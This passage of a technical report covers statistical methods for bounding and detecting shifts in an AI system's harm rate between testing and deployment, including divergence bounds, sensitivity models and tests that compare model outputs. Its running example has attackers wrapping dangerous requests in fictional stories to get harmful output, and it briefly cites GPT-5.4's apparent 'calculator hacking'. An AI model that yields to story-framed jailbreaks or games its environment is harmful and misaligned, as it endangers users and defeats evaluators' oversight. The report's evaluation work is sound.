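### Adding a limit on conditional shift

Ai and Ren measure conditional shift with an f-divergence. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(new density / old density) under the old distribution. The function f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. They assume that, for every input x, the outcome's distribution in deployment is within a divergence ρ of its distribution in the test. The distributions that satisfy this form an f-divergence ball of radius ρ.

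Suppose an interval contains the outcome with probability β under the test's conditional distribution. The lowest probability it can have under any distribution in the ball is

g(β) = the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

Only two probabilities appear here because discarding information can't increase a divergence (the data processing inequality). If two distributions of outcomes have a divergence of at most ρ, and we record only whether the outcome is in the interval, the resulting yes-or-no distributions also have a divergence of at most ρ.

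To guarantee 90% coverage, the evaluator needs the inverse of g. The value g⁻¹(90%) is the largest β for which g(β) is at most 90%. With a KL radius of 0.01, this value is about 93.7%, so the evaluator uses the weighted quantile at 93.7% instead of 90%.

Ai and Ren prove that the resulting interval covers the outcome with at least the target probability if the density ratio is exact and the radius is large enough. The weighted quantile gives 93.7% coverage on deployment inputs with the old conditional distribution. The conditional shift can then lower the coverage at each x from β to no less than g(β). Because g is convex, the average coverage after the shift is at least g(93.7%), which is 90%.

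If the evaluator estimates the density ratio, the guaranteed coverage falls by up to

½ g′ × E_P|ŵ − w|,

where ŵ is scaled to average 1 and g′ is the slope of g at the inflated level. The slope here is about 1.25, so an average error of 0.02 in the density ratio costs at most about 1.2 percentage points. In high dimensions the error can be much larger, and Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the whole ratio for this reason, although their method assumes pure covariate shift. Ai and Ren also give a version that adds a model of the scores, so that the loss depends on the product of the two estimation errors.

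The guarantee weakens gradually if the radius is too small. If the evaluator assumes a radius of 0.01 and the true divergence is 0.05, coverage is still at least 84.7%.

### Experiments against a bound on the joint shift

Ai and Ren compare their method with the one in *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same function g but sets a single limit on the joint shift in inputs and outcomes. The radius of that limit must therefore cover the covariate shift as well. If the conditional shift has a KL radius of ρ, the chain rule gives a joint radius of ρ plus the KL divergence between the two input distributions.

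In the simulation, the inputs had 50 normally distributed features, and the outcome depended on 10 of them. The covariate shift moved the means of two features by η in opposite directions, which gives a KL divergence of η². The conditional shift had a KL divergence of 0.01. The table shows the quantile each method needs for 90% coverage, calculated from these settings.

| η | KL divergence of the inputs | Quantile for the joint bound | Quantile for Ai and Ren's method |
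|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 99.994% | 93.7% |

A finite threshold at the 99.994% quantile requires about 17,000 calibration scores. The simulation used 1,000, so the joint method often produced intervals of infinite length, which the researchers plotted as 17, a length that no finite interval exceeded. Ai and Ren's intervals stayed finite and had almost exactly 90% coverage when computed with the true radius. Conformal prediction that made no allowance for conditional shift fell short of 90%, with or without reweighting.

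The close match at the true radius is partly due to the simulation's design. The simulated shift multiplied the probability of errors above the 93.7% quantile by 1.59 and of errors below it by 0.96, which is the worst shift in the ball for a 90% target. A milder shift with the same divergence would have left coverage above 90%.

Three experiments on real data had a target coverage of 80%. The first used records of 10,391 students from a study of a classroom intervention, with simulated outcomes and two features removed to create hidden differences. The second used data from New Yorkers to predict whether residents of South Dakota earned more than $50,000. The third used data from one study of people's willingness to share COVID headlines to predict responses in a replication. In all three, reweighting alone missed the target, the joint bound covered far more than 80%, and Ai and Ren's method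 came close to 80% for a wide range of radii between about 0.001 and 0.04.

These results are good evidence for treating the two shifts separately, but weaker evidence that an evaluator could pick the right radius, since the researchers needed the deployment labels to see which radii worked.

### From prediction intervals to a harm rate

For a harm rate, the relevant event is a harmful output, and the evaluator wants its highest probability instead of its lowest. If p is the harm probability before the conditional shift, the highest probability in the ball is U(p) = 1 − g(1 − p). Applying the same argument to every x gives

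R_Q ≤ U(E_P[w m_P]).

Suppose the reweighted harm rate is 0.1% and the KL radius is 0.01. The worst case is the value of z above 0.001 that solves

z log(z/0.001) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/0.999) = 0.01.

At z = 0.00816, the two terms are 0.0171 and −0.0071, which add up to 0.0100. The deployment risk could therefore be as high as 0.82%, about eight times the reweighted rate.

A bound on the harm rate is valid if the divergence averages at most the radius ρ over deployment inputs, even when some types of input exceed it. This is because f-divergences are jointly convex, so the divergence between two averages is at most the average divergence. In the request example, sensitive requests become ten times as dangerous, which is a KL divergence of 0.144, but ordinary requests don't change, so the average is only 0.007. With a radius of 0.01 and a reweighted rate of 0.06%, the bound is 0.66%, which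 is above the true risk of 0.51%. The joint bound needs a radius of 0.051 and gives 1.5%.

In practice, the evaluator should apply U to an upper confidence limit on the reweighted rate, such as the one from rejection sampling. The evaluator must also allow for errors in the density ratio before applying U. The evaluator who put the sensitive share at 4% instead of 5% has an average error of 0.02 in w. Ai and Ren's proof requires an allowance of half that error, or 1 percentage point, which raises the bound from 0.66% to about 2.8%.

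#### Why rare harms need very small radii

The table shows the highest harm rate that different KL radii allow.

| Reweighted rate | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.82% | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.38% | 2.3% |

A radius of 0.01 allows a 10% rate to rise by less than half, but it allows a rate of 0.01% to rise by a factor of 38. KL divergence averages over all outputs, so a large relative change in a rare output hardly affects it. For a small rate p, the radius that permits an increase by a factor of Γ is about

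p(Γ log Γ − Γ + 1).

Doubling a rate of 0.1% takes a radius of only 0.0004, and doubling a rate of 0.01% takes a tenth of that.

Better test results therefore lower the bound very slowly. With a radius of 0.01, the bound on R_Q falls below 0.1% only if the reweighted rate is below about 1.7 in 100 million. If the density ratio is at most 5, showing by rejection sampling that the rate is this low would take about 900 million tests without a harmful output.

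Other divergences give different bounds for the same radius ρ. With chi-squared divergence, the bound is p + √(ρ p(1 − p)), or 0.42% for p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.01. With total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, the bound is p + ρ, or 1.1% for the same values.

### Limiting the increase in conditional risk directly

An evaluator can avoid this scaling problem by assuming that no type of input becomes more than Γ times as dangerous. If m_Q(x) ≤ Γ m_P(x) for every x, then

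R_Q = E_P[w m_Q] ≤ Γ E_P[w m_P] ≤ Γ B R_P.

In the request example, Γ is 10. The bound from the reweighted rate is 0.60%. The cruder bound, which uses only B = 5 and R_P = 0.02% in place of the reweighted rate, is 1%. Both bounds are proportional to the harm rate, so evidence that lowers the estimated rate lowers them by the same factor.

This assumption comes from research on causation, where hidden differences between treated and untreated people can distort a comparison. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, trace it to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer. In that paper, Cornfield and colleagues argued that a hidden cause, such as a hormone, could explain the link only if its association with smoking was implausibly strong.

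Later models quantify the strength of the hidden cause. In Tan's 2006 model, learning the hidden feature z changes the odds that a person with features x receives the treatment by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. In Rosenbaum's 1987 model, the odds of treatment for two people with the same x but different hidden features differ by at most a factor of Γ. Jin, Ren and Candès note that Rosenbaum's condition is stronger, because any distribution that satisfies it also satisfies Tan's with the same Γ.

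To apply Tan's model to a harm rate, pool the evaluation and deployment inputs and treat "comes from deployment" as the treatment. Learning z then multiplies the odds of deployment by v(z|x), the hidden feature's density ratio from the section on adversaries. If v is at most Γ, then

m_Q(x) = ∫ harm(x, z) v(z|x) p(z|x) dz ≤ Γ m_P(x).

In the request example, fictional stories rise from 5% to 50% of sensitive requests, so v is 10 for requests with a story and 0.53 for those without. Tan's model allows this shift only if Γ is at least 10, while Rosenbaum's requires at least 10/0.53, or about 19. An evaluator who takes a plausible Γ from one model and uses it in the other can therefore set Γ wrong by almost a factor of two.

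The argument also covers changes in software or graders if z is the harm label itself. The two-sided condition then keeps the probability of a harmless output at or above (1 − m_P)/Γ, so m_Q ≤ 1 − (1 − m_P)/Γ. This limit is tighter than Γ m_P when harm is common. If 60% of outputs are harmful in the test and Γ is 2, it is 80%, while Γ m_P is 120%.

Ai and Ren criticise pointwise limits because a hidden feature that has a huge effect on very few people makes Γ infinite, while its average effect can be small. This matters less for a yes-or-no label, because a probability can't exceed 1, so m_Q/m_P is never above 1/m_P. But if a type of input never leads to harm in the test and sometimes does in deployment, no finite Γ or KL radius is large enough. A test environment without a browser would cause this problem for calculator hacking. A total variation limit still works in that case, but it adds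 ρ to every harm rate.

### Choosing the limit

The main objection to all these bounds is that nobody can learn ρ or Γ from unlabelled deployment data, for the reason given in the first section. A sceptic could add that assuming a value for Γ is close to assuming R_Q, since the smallest Γ for which the bound holds is R_Q divided by the reweighted rate.

This objection is correct, so a worst-case bound is no evidence that the risk is low. But the bound does turn a vague worry about conditional shift into a number that people can compare with past experience. Ai and Ren suggest either estimating the radius from a small labelled deployment sample, which the next section covers, or calculating results for a range of radii and letting the user choose.

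#### Using variation within the test data

Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing the radius from the test data alone. They look for groups of inputs, each above a minimum size, on which the prediction intervals have the lowest coverage. They then widen the intervals until coverage is adequate on nearly all such groups, and convert the wider intervals into a radius. Searching every group is infeasible when there are many features, so they either sample random directions in the feature space or use a regression to find one direction in which scores tend to rise.

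In the request example, sensitive requests have the highest harm rate of any group that makes up at least 1% of the test. Their rate is 1%, compared with 0.02% overall. A KL radius of about 0.03 on the joint shift covers this difference and gives a limit of 1% on R_Q, which is above the true 0.51%. The limit holds here by coincidence, because the radius reflects how much the harm rate varies between types of request in the test and would be the same whether or not users later adopted the dangerous wording. Cauchois and colleagues call their method heuristic, and it is better suited to covariate shift.

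#### Using past shifts

Records of earlier shifts are more informative. Cauchois and colleagues cite work by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt two standard image test sets using the original procedures. Models' error rates rose by 50% to 100%, so the total increase can reach a factor of two even when researchers try to change nothing.

OpenAI's replays measure the conditional shift itself. An evaluator who sets Γ from typical categories will miss cases like GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, where the environment accounted for a factor of at least 8. A Γ of 2 might seem cautious given GPT-5.5's median error of a factor of 1.2, but it would be too small for that case.

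The same case shows that a radius suited to common outcomes can be too large for rare ones. The increase in calculator hacking corresponded to a KL divergence of roughly 0.001 or less. A radius of 0.01, which worked well in Ai and Ren's experiments, would have given a worst-case bound of 200 to 300 per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.

#### Whether covariate shift predicts conditional shift

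In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) asked whether the shift researchers can observe indicates the size of the shift they can't. They used 680 studies from 65 sites in two projects where many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they tried to predict the result at one site using only its participants' recorded features, such as age, gender and education, and the full results from the other site.

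Reweighted prediction intervals, which assumed pure covariate shift, contained the other site's result less often than the intended 95%, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the shift. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in recorded features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

The researchers then measured both shifts on a common scale. The covariate shift t is the typical difference in a feature's mean between sites, in standard deviations:

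t = √(average over features of (E_Q[feature] − E_P[feature])²/Var_P(feature)).

For a harm label, the corresponding measure of conditional shift is

|E_Q[y − m_P(x)]|/s, where s is the standard deviation of y − m_P(x) under P.

The numerator is the size of the conditional term in the report's identity. Across hypotheses and pairs of sites, the conditional measure was usually smaller than t and tended to increase with t. Recorded features can still explain little of the difference between sites, because a large shift in a feature such as age has little effect on a result that barely depends on it.

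This suggests a simple interval, the reweighted estimate plus or minus t × s, which reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals with a KL radius also reached 95% coverage but were much wider, even though the researchers had used data to set the radius. When the researchers calibrated the ratio between the two shifts using results on other hypotheses, coverage was close to 95% and the intervals were nearly as short as those based on the true ratio.

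They explain the pattern with a model in which the population consists of many small, equally likely pieces, and each piece randomly becomes more or less common. No direction of change is special, so recorded and unrecorded features shift by similar amounts once standardised. Random assignment to treatment stays fixed, which makes the conditional measure even smaller.

In the request example, the share of sensitive requests rises by 0.4 standard deviations, and s is about 1.4 percentage points. The interval's upper end is 0.63%, above the true risk of 0.51%. But the result depends heavily on which features the evaluator records. With nine more features that don't shift, t falls to 0.13 and the upper end falls to 0.24%, well below the true risk. If attackers change only their wording, so the mix of topics stays the same, t is zero and the interval shrinks to the test rate of 0.02%, although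 the true risk is 0.11%.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler limit their claim to shifts like those in their data, where experimenters tried to keep everything the same and there was no adversary. They say the model may fail if, for example, the recruitment strategy changes. Introducing a new tool or a new group of users is a similar deliberate change. Their evidence supports using t as a guide for ordinary drift between similar user populations, preferably after checking it on earlier releases, but not as a limit on what attackers can do.

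#### Reporting the shift that would change a decision

An evaluator can also report how large the conditional shift would have to be to change the decision, instead of choosing a limit for it. Jin, Ren and Candès do this for the effect of a treatment on one person. Their Γ-value is the smallest Γ at which the prediction interval for the effect includes zero. In data on a programme that encouraged students to see ability as something they can develop, 7.2% of students had a Γ-value above 2, and a few had values as high as 5. Only strong hidden differences could explain away the apparent benefit for those students.

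For a harm rate, the calculation is to divide the decision threshold by the estimated rate. Suppose a developer will release a model only if R_Q is below 0.5%. The reweighted rate in the request example is 0.06%, so the decision changes if inputs become 8.4 times as dangerous, which corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.006. If the developer uses the upper confidence limit of 0.097% from rejection sampling, the factor is 5.2.

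The factor is easier to judge when the evaluator ties it to a particular change. If only sensitive requests become more dangerous, they would have to become 9.8 times as dangerous to push the risk above 0.5%. That would happen if the share of these requests with the fictional-story wording rose from 5% to 49%. People who know the product can discuss whether this is likely, but few would have an opinion on a KL radius of 0.006.

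Cornfield's argument worked because doctors knew enough about hormones and smoking to dismiss a hidden cause that strong. Evaluators may know enough to make a similar argument about ordinary users whose habits change slowly, but not about adversaries, who can exceed any fixed Γ.

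## Testing for conditional shift with labelled samples from both populations

After release, an evaluator can grade a random sample of real outputs and compare the grades with the test results. These grades give information about m_Q(x), which ungraded inputs do not. The evaluator can use them to estimate how much of a change in the harm rate comes from conditional shift, or at least to find evidence that some has occurred.

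### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

Cai and colleagues give an example from 2018 census data. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job. It was correct for 70% of people from that state whom it had not been trained on, but for only 61% of people in Maryland.

To find out why, the researchers compare the two conditional risks on the same inputs, where m(x) is now the probability of a wrong prediction. Some kinds of people are common in one state and rare in the other, so the comparison needs inputs that both states have. The researchers therefore define a shared distribution S, with density proportional to

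p(x) q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the input densities in P (West Virginia) and Q (Maryland). A kind of person who is common in both states is also common in S, and one who is missing from either state is missing from S. The change in risk then splits into three terms:

R_Q − R_P = (E_S[m_P] − E_P[m_P]) + E_S[m_Q − m_P] + (E_Q[m_Q] − E_S[m_Q]).

The middle term, E_S[m_Q − m_P], measures conditional shift, and the other two measure covariate shift. E_S[m_P] − E_P[m_P] is large when the inputs both populations share are harder than the typical training input. E_Q[m_Q] − E_S[m_Q] is large when the model does badly on inputs it rarely or never saw in training.

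The researchers reweight the labelled examples from each state to estimate the averages over S. The weight on a West Virginian is proportional to q/(p + q), which is half the relative density ratio with a = 0.5. Because q/(p + q) never exceeds 1, no single example can dominate the estimate.

The table shows results for Maryland and for two models trained on unusually young samples and then applied to the general population. All figures are percentage points of lost accuracy, with standard errors of at most about 1 point.

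| Training data | E_S[m_P] − E_P[m_P] | Conditional shift | E_Q[m_Q] − E_S[m_Q] |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, applied to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

Conditional shift accounts for about three quarters of the loss in Maryland. The researchers had created this shift by leaving education out of the features. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated, so education acted as a hidden feature. A new West Virginia model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

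Reweighting would have been the wrong remedy there, but it worked for the model whose training data had too many young people, raising its accuracy from 69% to 80%. These results are good evidence that the method can identify a known cause, but they don't show how often conditional shift is the cause in practice, because the researchers created all three shifts themselves.

A fourth example, which uses satellite images, shows a risk of summarizing the input. One model lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images, almost all from covariate shift in its learned features. A second model, whose learned features were hard to tell apart between old and new images, lost only 1.7 points from covariate shift but 5.3 from conditional shift, so its total loss was still about 7. If an evaluator shortens the description x, loss could similarly move from covariate shift to conditional shift.

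The shared distribution also gives little weight to inputs that are rare in testing. In the request example, sensitive requests make up 1% of evaluation, 5% of deployment and 1.7% of S. When they become ten times as dangerous, the harm rate rises by 0.49 percentage points. Under the identity in the first section, 0.45 points of this rise count as conditional shift. Under the three-term split, only 0.15 points do, and another 0.33 fall in E_Q[m_Q] − E_S[m_Q], which looks like covariate shift.

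### Comparing harm rates for one type of request

A measured difference between two samples may be due to chance. The null hypothesis in a test for conditional shift is that, for every description x that occurs in both P and Q, outputs for inputs with that description have the same distribution in both. For a yes-or-no harm label, this means m_P(x) = m_Q(x). The mix of inputs can still differ in any way between P and Q.

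With only a few types of request, the evaluator can compare the harm rates for each type separately and doesn't need a density ratio. The main question is how many labels this takes. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With equal groups, the normal approximation gives

n = 7.85 × [m_P(1 − m_P) + m_Q(1 − m_Q)]/(m_Q − m_P)²

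graded outputs per group. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal quantiles for the false-alarm rate and the power.

| Risk in the test | Risk in deployment | Graded outputs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

The tenfold rise in risk among sensitive requests is therefore easy to detect, but detecting a tripling of the risk from ordinary requests requires a very large sample. For a given relative increase, a harm that is a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as many labels to detect.

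The approximation is rough when the counts are small. With 100 sensitive requests per group, the test group contains one harmful output on average. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, has about 77% power at that sample size.

Graded deployment outputs are often harder to get than test results. If a very large test has already established that the risk of a harmful output on a sensitive request is 1%, 42 graded deployment outputs for such requests are enough to detect a rise to 10% about 80% of the time. Three or more harmful outputs among the 42 would be a statistically significant increase.

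Sorting requests by type before grading also reduces the number of outputs to grade. About 2,000 deployment requests contain 100 sensitive ones, and the evaluator only has to grade the outputs for those. Comparing the overall harm rates of 0.06% and 0.51% would take about 2,200 graded outputs from each population, even if the test already had the same mix of requests as deployment.

Grading errors also increase the sample size needed. With the grader from the first section's example, a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% appears as a rise from 0.11% to 0.13%, and detecting it takes about 470,000 outputs per group instead of 78,000.

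Testing many types also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing each type at the 0.25% level keeps that chance below 5%, but nearly doubles the number of labels needed per type.

### A test for detailed descriptions

Counting doesn't work when x is a long vector of numbers and no two inputs have the same description. For this case, *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) builds a test from the weighted ranks of conformal prediction.

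1. Split the labelled data from each population into a part for fitting and a part for testing.
2. On the fitting part, train a classifier to tell P from Q using x alone, which gives an estimate ŵ(x) of the density ratio. Train another classifier using x and y together. Combining the two gives an estimate of V(x, y), the probability of y given x under P divided by its probability under Q.
3. From the testing part, take K deployment examples and match each one with its own batch of b evaluation examples.
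4. Give each of the b + 1 examples in a group a weight proportional to ŵ(x), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Let U be the total weight of the examples with a lower V than the deployment example, plus a random fraction of the weight of those with the same V, including the deployment example itself.
6. Calculate T = √(12K) × (1/2 − the average of U). At the 5% level, reject the null hypothesis if T is above 1.645.

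If there is no conditional shift and the weights are correct, U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Under conditional shift, deployment examples tend to have outputs that are more likely under Q than under P, so their V is low and the average of U falls below 1/2.

A bad estimate of V only reduces the test's power, but a bad estimate of w can cause false alarms. Hu and Lei simulated an outcome that depended on five features, four of which had different means in the two populations. The conditional shift, when present, raised every outcome by half a standard deviation of the noise. The table shows how often the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level with b = 10.

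| Classifier | False alarms, 1,000 deployment examples | False alarms, 5,000 deployment examples | Power, 1,000 deployment examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Neural network | 5.2% | 5.2% | 91.0% |
| Random forest | 35.7% | 83.3% | 79.4% |

The random forest estimated the density ratio badly, and the test's false alarms became more frequent with more data. With the true density ratio, false alarms stayed close to 5%. An error in ŵ can shift the average of U just as conditional shift does, and a larger sample makes that effect easier to detect. The evaluator can improve ŵ by collecting more ungraded inputs.

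On real data, nobody knows the true ratio. Hu and Lei divided 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils (wing sections) mainly by air speed, then removed air speed from the features. With b = 5, the test gave a p-value below 0.001 when they estimated the ratio with logistic regression and 0.41 when they used a neural network. They trust the neural network more because it misclassified 8% of examples, compared with 20% for logistic regression. Their preference is reasonable, but an error of 8% also means the two groups barely overlap. The test may then have little power, so the large p-value is weak evidence that no shift occurred.

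The test is also inefficient for a yes-or-no harm label, because most outputs are harmless and therefore tied, which makes U mostly random noise. Among sensitive requests, V is 0.1 for a harmful output and 1.1 for a harmless one. Even with perfect ratios and very large batches, a rise in risk from 1% to 10% lowers the average of U only from 0.5 to 0.455. Detecting this takes about 270 deployment examples, compared with 42 for a simple count.

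### Why every test needs an assumption

Hu and Lei's test relies on an accurate density ratio. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves that some assumption is unavoidable when x and y have continuous distributions. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α for every pair of populations without conditional shift, its power is also at most α against every conditional shift, whatever the sample size. Such a test is no more powerful than rejecting the null hypothesis at random with probability α.

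The reason is that no two inputs in the data have exactly the same description. Suppose 1% of the sensitive test outputs are harmful and 10% of the sensitive deployment outputs are. Conditional shift would explain the difference, but so would a single conditional risk m(x) that jumps up and down over tiny distances, if deployment inputs fall on the high-risk points more often. No finite sample can rule out such a function, so a test that limits the false alarm rate for every possible m(x) can never reject the null hypothesis more often than that rate, even when the conditional risk has shifted.

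This is the statistical version of the argument from the complete input. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only a handful of request types, because each type occurs many times in both samples.

When inputs are described in detail, the evaluator could assume that m(x) changes smoothly, so that similar inputs have similar risks. This assumption is questionable for language models, given how much paraphrasing changed the risk in the experiment by Angell and colleagues.

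#### Using tests of conditional independence

Lee and colleagues also show how to use tests developed for a better-studied problem, conditional independence. They pool the two samples and let Z denote the population each example came from. The null hypothesis is then that y and Z are independent given x, which means that once x is known, an example's population doesn't help to predict its label.

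These tests usually assume that Z is random for each example, but here the evaluator has fixed the two sample sizes. To address this, the evaluator randomly draws how many examples to use from each population, aiming for slightly fewer than are available. If the number drawn for either population exceeds its supply, the evaluator accepts the null hypothesis. Otherwise, the evaluator shuffles the chosen examples and runs the test. With 1,000 examples per population and the researchers' settings, this keeps about 95% of the data.

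One such test is the generalized covariance measure, which Shah and Peters introduced. It has three steps:

1. Predict y from x, and predict Z from x.
2. For each example, multiply the two prediction errors.
3. Check whether the average product differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

For a harm label and samples of equal size, this average is proportional to E_S[m_Q − m_P], the conditional term in the decomposition by Cai and colleagues. The test therefore misses a conditional shift that raises the risk for some inputs and lowers it for others by amounts that cancel out in the average.

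Lee and colleagues compared 12 tests. The next table shows the power of four of them at the largest sample size, 2,000, when the outcome rose by 0.5 and x had ten features. The reweighted tests adjust one sample so that its inputs match the other's, then check for any remaining difference. One does this check with a classifier, and the other with the average similarity between pairs of examples.

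| Test | Density ratio without an upper limit | Bounded density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lei's test | 68.8% | 99.6% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 70.2% | 93.0% |
| Reweighted classifier test | 8.8% | 99.0% |
| Reweighted similarity test | 9.4% | 100% |

False-alarm rates for these tests were between 2.4% and 7.0%. All four worked well with a bounded ratio, but the reweighted tests detected almost nothing without a bound. No test was best in every simulation, and the generalized covariance measure lost power in one with much noisier outcomes. On a dataset with 81 features, several tests had too many false alarms when the researchers estimated the ratio by ordinary logistic regression. An evaluator should therefore check the false-alarm rate on data with no conditional shift, for example by drawing two samples with different mixes of inputs from the same set of test results.

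#### Estimating the size of the shift

A worst-case bound requires the size of the conditional shift, not just evidence that it exists. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, estimate this size using the chain rule for KL divergence. They train one classifier on x and y together to estimate the total divergence between the populations, and another on x alone to estimate the part due to the inputs. They then subtract the second estimate from the first to estimate the conditional divergence averaged over deployment inputs, which is the radius ρ in the previous section.

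Suppose 10 of 100 sensitive deployment outputs are harmful, and ordinary requests are as safe as before. The estimated radius is then 0.007. But the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate of sensitive requests is 4.9% to 17.6%, so the radius could be from about 0.002 to 0.018. The same labels also estimate R_Q directly, so the evaluator no longer needs a worst-case bound for the current model. The estimated radius is more useful for the next model, if there is reason to expect a conditional shift of similar size.

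To test whether the conditional divergence is above zero, Polo and colleagues fit a model of y given x. They repeatedly replace the deployment labels with random draws from this model and check how often the estimated divergence is at least as large as the estimate from the real labels. Errors in the fitted model can add to the false-alarm rate. If the model puts the risk for sensitive requests at 0.8% when it is 1%, their bound allows an extra 8 percentage points of false alarms with 100 outputs from such requests, and 26 points with 1,000.

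### Sending identical prompts to two systems

All of these tests have to separate a change in outputs from a change in inputs. An evaluator who can run both systems can avoid the problem by sending them the same prompts. The density ratio is then 1, so any difference beyond chance must come from the systems.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use this design to check whether a company that offers access to a model is running the version it claims. For each prompt, they collect several outputs from a reference copy of the model and several from the company's service. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

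MMD = average similarity within the reference outputs + average similarity within the service's outputs − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

The similarity of two outputs is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) computed from these similarities is zero on average if the two systems are identical. The researchers repeatedly draw two samples from the reference copy and compute the MMD between them to find out how large it could be by chance.

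The simulations used 25 prompts that asked the system to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of 10 outputs per prompt from each system. The altered models either stored their weights at lower numerical precision or added a hidden watermark to their text. The test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level, although it had much less power to detect the mildest loss of precision, from 32 bits to 16.

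The test also detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were still Wikipedia passages. When one model was replaced with another, the test almost always detected the change, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of one company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

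*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. The prompts came from four benchmarks, including two sets of harmful requests. On mathematics and science questions, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed significantly from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the samples tested.

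#### Adapting the design to harmful outputs

These tests respond to any difference in wording, and most differences have nothing to do with harm. On coding prompts, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). A service could fail a test because of a watermark that has no effect on safety. It could also pass while its rate of a rare harm had tripled, since a few hundred outputs would probably contain no examples of it.

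An evaluator can instead compare only the harm labels. If the similarity of two outputs is 1 when both are harmful and 0 otherwise, the expected MMD for a prompt is the squared difference between the two systems' harm probabilities. Averaging over prompts then detects changes in either direction, because squared differences can't cancel out. Rare harms still require a large number of outputs.

A test can also miss a change because of which prompts it includes. If a software change affects 1% of prompts, a random set of 25 has only a 22% chance of including at least one of them, and taking more outputs from the same 25 would not raise that chance.

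Using identical prompts also excludes every change in what users send. In the request example, the evaluator could run the sensitive test requests through the production system and find a harm rate of 1%, the same as in the test. The deployment risk of sensitive requests would still be 10%, because real users put half of them in a fictional story. This design is best for isolating changes in the model, its tools and its system prompt, as OpenAI did when it replayed GPT-5.4's conversations. The evaluator needs graded outputs from real requests to detect changes in users' wording.

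### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose the evaluator grades 100 outputs on sensitive requests from the test and 100 from deployment, and finds one harmful output in each group. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% upper limit on the deployment risk of sensitive requests is 4.7%. If ordinary requests are as safe as before, R_Q could be 0.24%, four times the reweighted estimate. A comparison of this size would have less than a 10% chance of detecting an increase in risk from 1% to 2%.

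The upper limit is therefore more useful than the p-value. An evaluator who wants evidence that the risk has not doubled can make "the risk is at least 2%" the null hypothesis and try to reject it. If the true risk is still 1%, the test requires about 1,000 graded deployment outputs to have 80% power at the 5% level.

With detailed descriptions, a non-significant result is even harder to interpret, because low power may come from a poor estimate of V, a lack of overlap or a shift that cancels out on average. The evaluator can measure power by adding an artificial shift to the data, such as changing some harmless labels to harmful, and checking how often the test detects it. This only measures power against shifts of that kind.

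With enough labels, a test will detect a rise in risk from 1% to 1.1%, which may not affect any decision. After a significant result, the evaluator still has to estimate how much R_Q has changed.

The sample also has to be random. Sampling only outputs that users report as harmful would make the deployment risk look too high, while leaving out private chats or business accounts could make it look too low. Even a random sample only covers the period when the evaluator collected it. If attackers discover the fictional-story wording a week later, the earlier test can't detect the change. Repeating the same test every week would eventually produce a false alarm unless the evaluator uses a test designed for repeated checks.

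## Detecting a shift while a system is running

Repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many types of request at once does. Running a test at the 5% level on fresh data every day gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and 79% within 30 days, even if nothing has changed. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the chance grows more slowly, to about 19% after ten tests, but a false alarm is still certain eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that dividing the 5% among all the tests is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between tests that share data.

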